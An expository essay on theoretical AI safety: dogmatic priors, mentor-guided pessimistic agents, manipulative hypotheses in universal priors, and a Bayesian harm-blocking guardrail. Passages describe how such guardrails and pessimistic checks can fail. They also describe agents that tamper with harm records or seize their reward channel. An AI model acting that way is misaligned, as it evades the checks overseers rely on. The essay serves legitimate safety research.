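A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2. If a program asks this about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

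Meulemans and colleagues use this oracle to define agents that consider every computable universe as well as universes containing other agents of the same kind. The agents can therefore predict one another consistently. But no program can implement the oracle exactly, so this solution to the problem of prior support takes the agent further from one that anyone could build.

It also changes how the agent decides, because the agent now treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that reasons this way cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The mentor-guided agents learn about the world only from how it responds to their actions, so someone would have to check whether the proofs about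 them still hold for agents that also learn from their own choices.

### A prior that freezes the agent

A bad prior can make an agent act badly even if it gives the true world positive weight. The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines the language programs are written in. For prediction, this choice matters little in the long run, because switching machines changes a program's length, and hence the bound on prediction errors, by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

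Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Let $\nu$ be a world-model that agrees with the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. The new prior combines the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\nu$ has about 99% of the weight. This weight doesn't change while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ then make the same predictions. Deviating has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so the agent keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

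Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly. With a long enough horizon, an agent with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ gets an average reward of 1/3 forever, although guessing at random would get 1/2.

The world-model $\nu$ works like the rival world in the pessimistic agent's safety proof, with "the agent deviates from $\pi$" as the event. However, the dogmatic prior gives $\nu$ nearly all the weight.

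Such priors are hard to exclude by requiring a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine can translate programs to and from some reference machine with few extra bits. But with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run every program for the reference machine with only 7 extra bits. Translation in the other direction also takes few extra bits if $\pi$ is simple. This requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

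### What a mentor can correct

Extra exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior, but Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A mentor can free the agent more safely. If the mentor deviates from $\pi$ and receives an ordinary reward, that falsifies the world-model $\nu$'s prediction, and $\nu$'s weight drops to zero.

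How soon this happens depends on the rule for calling the mentor. Suppose the boxed agent gives the dogma a weight of 99% and expects its mentor to deviate from $\pi$. Seeing the result of a deviation would show whether the dogma is true, for an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. With $\eta=1$, the agent would let the mentor act in about 8% of episodes, so it would probably lose its dogma within a few dozen episodes. But if the agent is also sure that the mentor follows $\pi$, it expects to learn almost nothing and may not ask for a very long time. The Golden Handcuffs agent calls mentors on a fixed schedule, so it keeps calling them whatever its prior is.

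Its performance bound is also less sensitive to a bad prior, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the true world's weight. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ makes that weight about 100 times smaller. If the weight was $2^{-1000}$ before, the logarithmic term grows by less than 1%.

However, a mentor guarantees only that the agent will do as well as the mentor. If the mentor never enters the right half of a grid, the agent may keep believing that half is hell.

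A prior that is too bold is harder to correct than one that is too fearful, because a mentor can show that a feared action is harmless but can't safely show that an untested action is deadly. Suppose the universal machine needs 1,000 bits to express "and then end all reward". Worlds in which an untested action has that effect would have so little weight that the pessimistic agent would not include them at any practical β. Training could not raise their weight relative to the true world's.

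### Hypotheses that manipulate

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a universal prior could favor manipulative hypotheses without anyone choosing a bad machine. His argument generalizes the scenario Wei Dai raised against the boxed agent, in which a world-model contains intelligent beings who predict accurately at first and later deceive the agent.

The main question is whether such a hypothesis could have a shorter program than an honest one. An honest world-model has to specify the laws of physics and then locate the agent's data within the universe. Suppose the laws take 400 bits and locating the data takes 300. Beings in another universe could work out which streams of data are likely to influence important decisions, and predict only those. If the laws of their universe also take 400 bits, locating their predictions takes 200, and choosing one of about a thousand streams takes 10, their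 hypothesis is 90 bits shorter and would start with about $10^{27}$ times the weight of the honest one.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the place where the beings write their predictions took 300 bits to specify instead of 200, the honest hypothesis would have the greater prior weight.

The beings also have to predict almost perfectly. If they give each observation 1% less probability than the honest model does, they lose about 145 bits over 10,000 steps, which more than cancels a head start of 90 bits. A defender of Christiano's argument can answer that the universal prior doesn't penalize computing time, so the beings may be able to simulate the agent's world exactly. Priors that limit or penalize time or memory, like the boxed agent's, weaken this answer.

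As long as the true world is in the pessimistic agent's plausible set, the manipulators cannot use a false model that predicts great rewards to make a plan look better than it is, because the agent judges each plan by the lowest value that any model in the set gives it. But a false model can still make plans look worse than they are. Like the dogmatic prior, it might predict ruin after every action except one.

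If the remaining action is unprecedented and β is high enough, the plausible set also contains another world in which that action leads to ruin. Every plan then has a worst-case value of 0, so the mentor decides. But if the action is familiar, the agent may take it. The manipulators could therefore steer the agent among familiar actions or make it ask unnecessary questions. Each false threat can work only until the mentor takes one of the other actions and nothing terrible happens. This protection depends on the true world staying in the plausible set, and a large head start for the manipulators could exclude it.

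### Simplicity in neural networks

Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent papers by Gon Buzaglo, Sanae Lotfi, Chris Mingard and their colleagues as evidence that deep networks succeed because they approximate prediction with a universal prior. If so, they suggest, engineers might be able to adapt existing methods to build a Golden Handcuffs agent.

A preference for simple explanations would help such an agent predict well, but the safety proofs depend more specifically on how much weight the agent gives to hypotheses that predict ruin after an unprecedented event. A network cannot learn the right weight from training data. Two networks could fit all the data equally well, and one might assign a one-in-a-million chance of ruin to a new event while the other assigns almost none. Evidence that networks generally learn simple functions is not enough to determine which of these a designer would get.

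Designers could also train pessimism directly. Ebtekar and Cohen mention that Xu and colleagues did this with neural networks in 2025, though in a different context.

The small software project *pessimistic agents* implements a computable version of Cohen and Hutter's design. It uses Q-values, which estimate the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action in a given state. The program keeps a distribution for each Q-value to represent its uncertainty and chooses actions by a low quantile of that distribution. If its estimates are spread evenly from 0.68 to 0.72 for a familiar action and from 0 to 1 for a novel one, an agent that uses the 5th percentile will value the familiar action at 0.682 and the novel one at 0.05.

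The developers report that a version with a finite table of states shows the expected behavior and safety results. They list a version with deep networks as unfinished. The finite table is a serious limitation because the agent can recognize when it returns to the same state. For a weak agent there, Cohen and Hutter suggest the simpler rule of taking only actions that the mentor has already taken in the same state. They designed the pessimistic agent for worlds in which the same state hardly ever recurs, and results from the finite table don't show how it behaves in those worlds.

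Ebtekar and Cohen proposed their agent without an implementation and list computable approximations as future work.

### A guardrail that looks for cautious theories

Developers could add a pessimistic check to an existing agent instead of building a pessimistic one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

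The guardrail keeps posterior weights for theories of how the world works. Each theory $\tau$ gives a probability of harm, $P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$, where $x$ is the situation and proposed action and $D$ is the data so far. The guardrail then looks for a theory that is both plausible and cautious:

$$\tilde\tau\in\arg\max_\tau\ P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D).$$

It uses the probability of harm according to $\tilde\tau$ as its estimate. Suppose there are three theories:

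| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.0070 |
| B | 0.28 | 2% | 0.0056 |
| C | 0.02 | 60% | 0.0120 |

The weighted average risk is about 2.5%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action. Theory C has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action.

If the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution and the true theory $\tau^*$ has positive prior weight, $\tau^*$ eventually has the largest weight and keeps it. From then on, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk. The product for $\tilde\tau$ is by definition at least as large as the product for $\tau^*$, and $\tilde\tau$ has no more weight than $\tau^*$, so $\tilde\tau$ must predict at least as much harm.

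The designers don't know when that point has come. On average, each observation increases the log of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by the KL divergence between their predictions. If the true theory predicts that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and a rival predicts 51%, the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. A rival that starts with 1,000 times as much weight would keep the larger weight for about 35,000 tosses.

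An agent's observations usually depend on what happened before, and in that case the true theory may never gain most of the weight. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for this case, which hold with a probability that the designers choose. For example, the inequality behind the pessimistic agent's safety theorem implies that if the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never falls to 0.00001. The guardrail can therefore consider all theories above that weight and use the highest probability of harm among them. But a single false theory with a weight just above 0.00001 could then block a harmless action.

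The guardrail has an advantage over agents that avoid all novelty, because it blocks an action only if a plausible theory predicts harm. A new medicine would be acceptable if no plausible theory predicted harm from it. However, the guardrail needs information about harm, which the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent do not need. Bengio and colleagues leave producing suitable data to future work. They also consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm by steering toward situations where harm occurs but is not recorded.

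If the true theory is missing from the list and the observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. This is a weak substitute for the guarantee, because a theory can be closest overall by predicting common events well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

### Which guarantees survive approximation

Cohen and Hutter's theorems hold for any countable set of world-models that meets the assumptions about prior support, so an agent doesn't need the universal prior. The safety theorem also requires the set to contain the rival world for each relevant event.

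Designers could therefore write 100 world-models by hand and give each one 1,000 rivals, one for each disaster they can think of. Suppose each model has as much weight as its rivals combined, so that $c_E$ is 0.001. Once the true world has a weight of 0.5, a 1% limit on the probability of failure requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $5\times10^{-6}$. This is about a thousand times less demanding than the earlier value for a 20-bit event. But one of the 100 models has to be exactly right, and the designers have to list the disasters in advance, which the original theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

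Performance degrades gradually when beliefs are approximate. If every estimate of a plan's value is within 0.05 of the truth, the plan that looks best is at most 0.1 worse than the mentor's policy. An engineer can make the estimates more accurate and expect the shortfall to shrink.

Safety is much more sensitive to approximation. The pessimistic agent may refuse a dangerous action because of a single world-model with a weight of a few billionths. An approximation that drops this model hardly changes any average forecast, but it removes the reason to refuse. In the Golden Handcuffs agent with $L=2^{31}$, dropping a one-in-a-billion hypothesis of permanent ruin raises the expected value by about 2, which can be enough to prevent a call to the mentor. Similarly, the guardrail's risk estimate is too low if the search for a cautious theory misses the most alarming plausible one.

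A few guarantees do not depend on accurate beliefs. The Golden Handcuffs agent explores on a fixed schedule, so its limit on exploratory steps holds however badly it predicts. Consensus sampling, which already works with existing language models, bounds risk in terms of the models' actual outputs, so it does not assume that a list of models includes the true one. Its bound is useful only if enough of the models are safe.

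### The case for idealized agents, and against them

The strongest reason to study these agents is that some problems remain even with unlimited computing power. Cohen and Hutter stress that nobody had a general way to make an agent avoid unforeseen failures, even with unlimited computation. If an agent with perfect inference would seize its reward channel, better hardware will not make its design safe. Idealized agents also let researchers drop assumptions that might fail for very capable systems, such as the assumption that every mistake is reversible.

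Ebtekar and Cohen add that experiments alone are not enough, because theory can reveal possible failures that tests have not produced and help predict whether a good result will carry over to new conditions. Genewein and colleagues similarly use universal AI to give some formal grounding to their discussion of systems beyond human level.

Leike and Hutter conclude that no useful and objective optimality result remains for AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for each one there is a computable world that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. They therefore regard AIXI as a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of universal machine, which determines the prior. The results for mentor-guided agents use a firmer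 standard, because they compare the agent's performance with that of an actual mentor, but the constants in the safety theorems still depend on the machine.

A critic can also object that the theorems protect against the wrong failures. A real agent may cause a disaster because its network has learned a poor approximation, its planner has missed a sequence of actions, or its designers have left out the relevant event. The proofs assume the first two away, and the universal prior rules out the third because it covers everything a program can describe.

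The results that identify a problem are easier to use than the safety guarantees. A developer who suspects that a language model gives too much probability to some simple, harmful pattern already has reason to take the warning about KL budgets seriously, and can test for the pattern, as Cohen and colleagues did with the silent teacher. Relying on the pessimistic agent's safety theorem is harder because the developer would have to know that an approximation keeps every relevant rival world-model, including those that describe events nobody has thought of, and no experiment on ordinary data can establish this.
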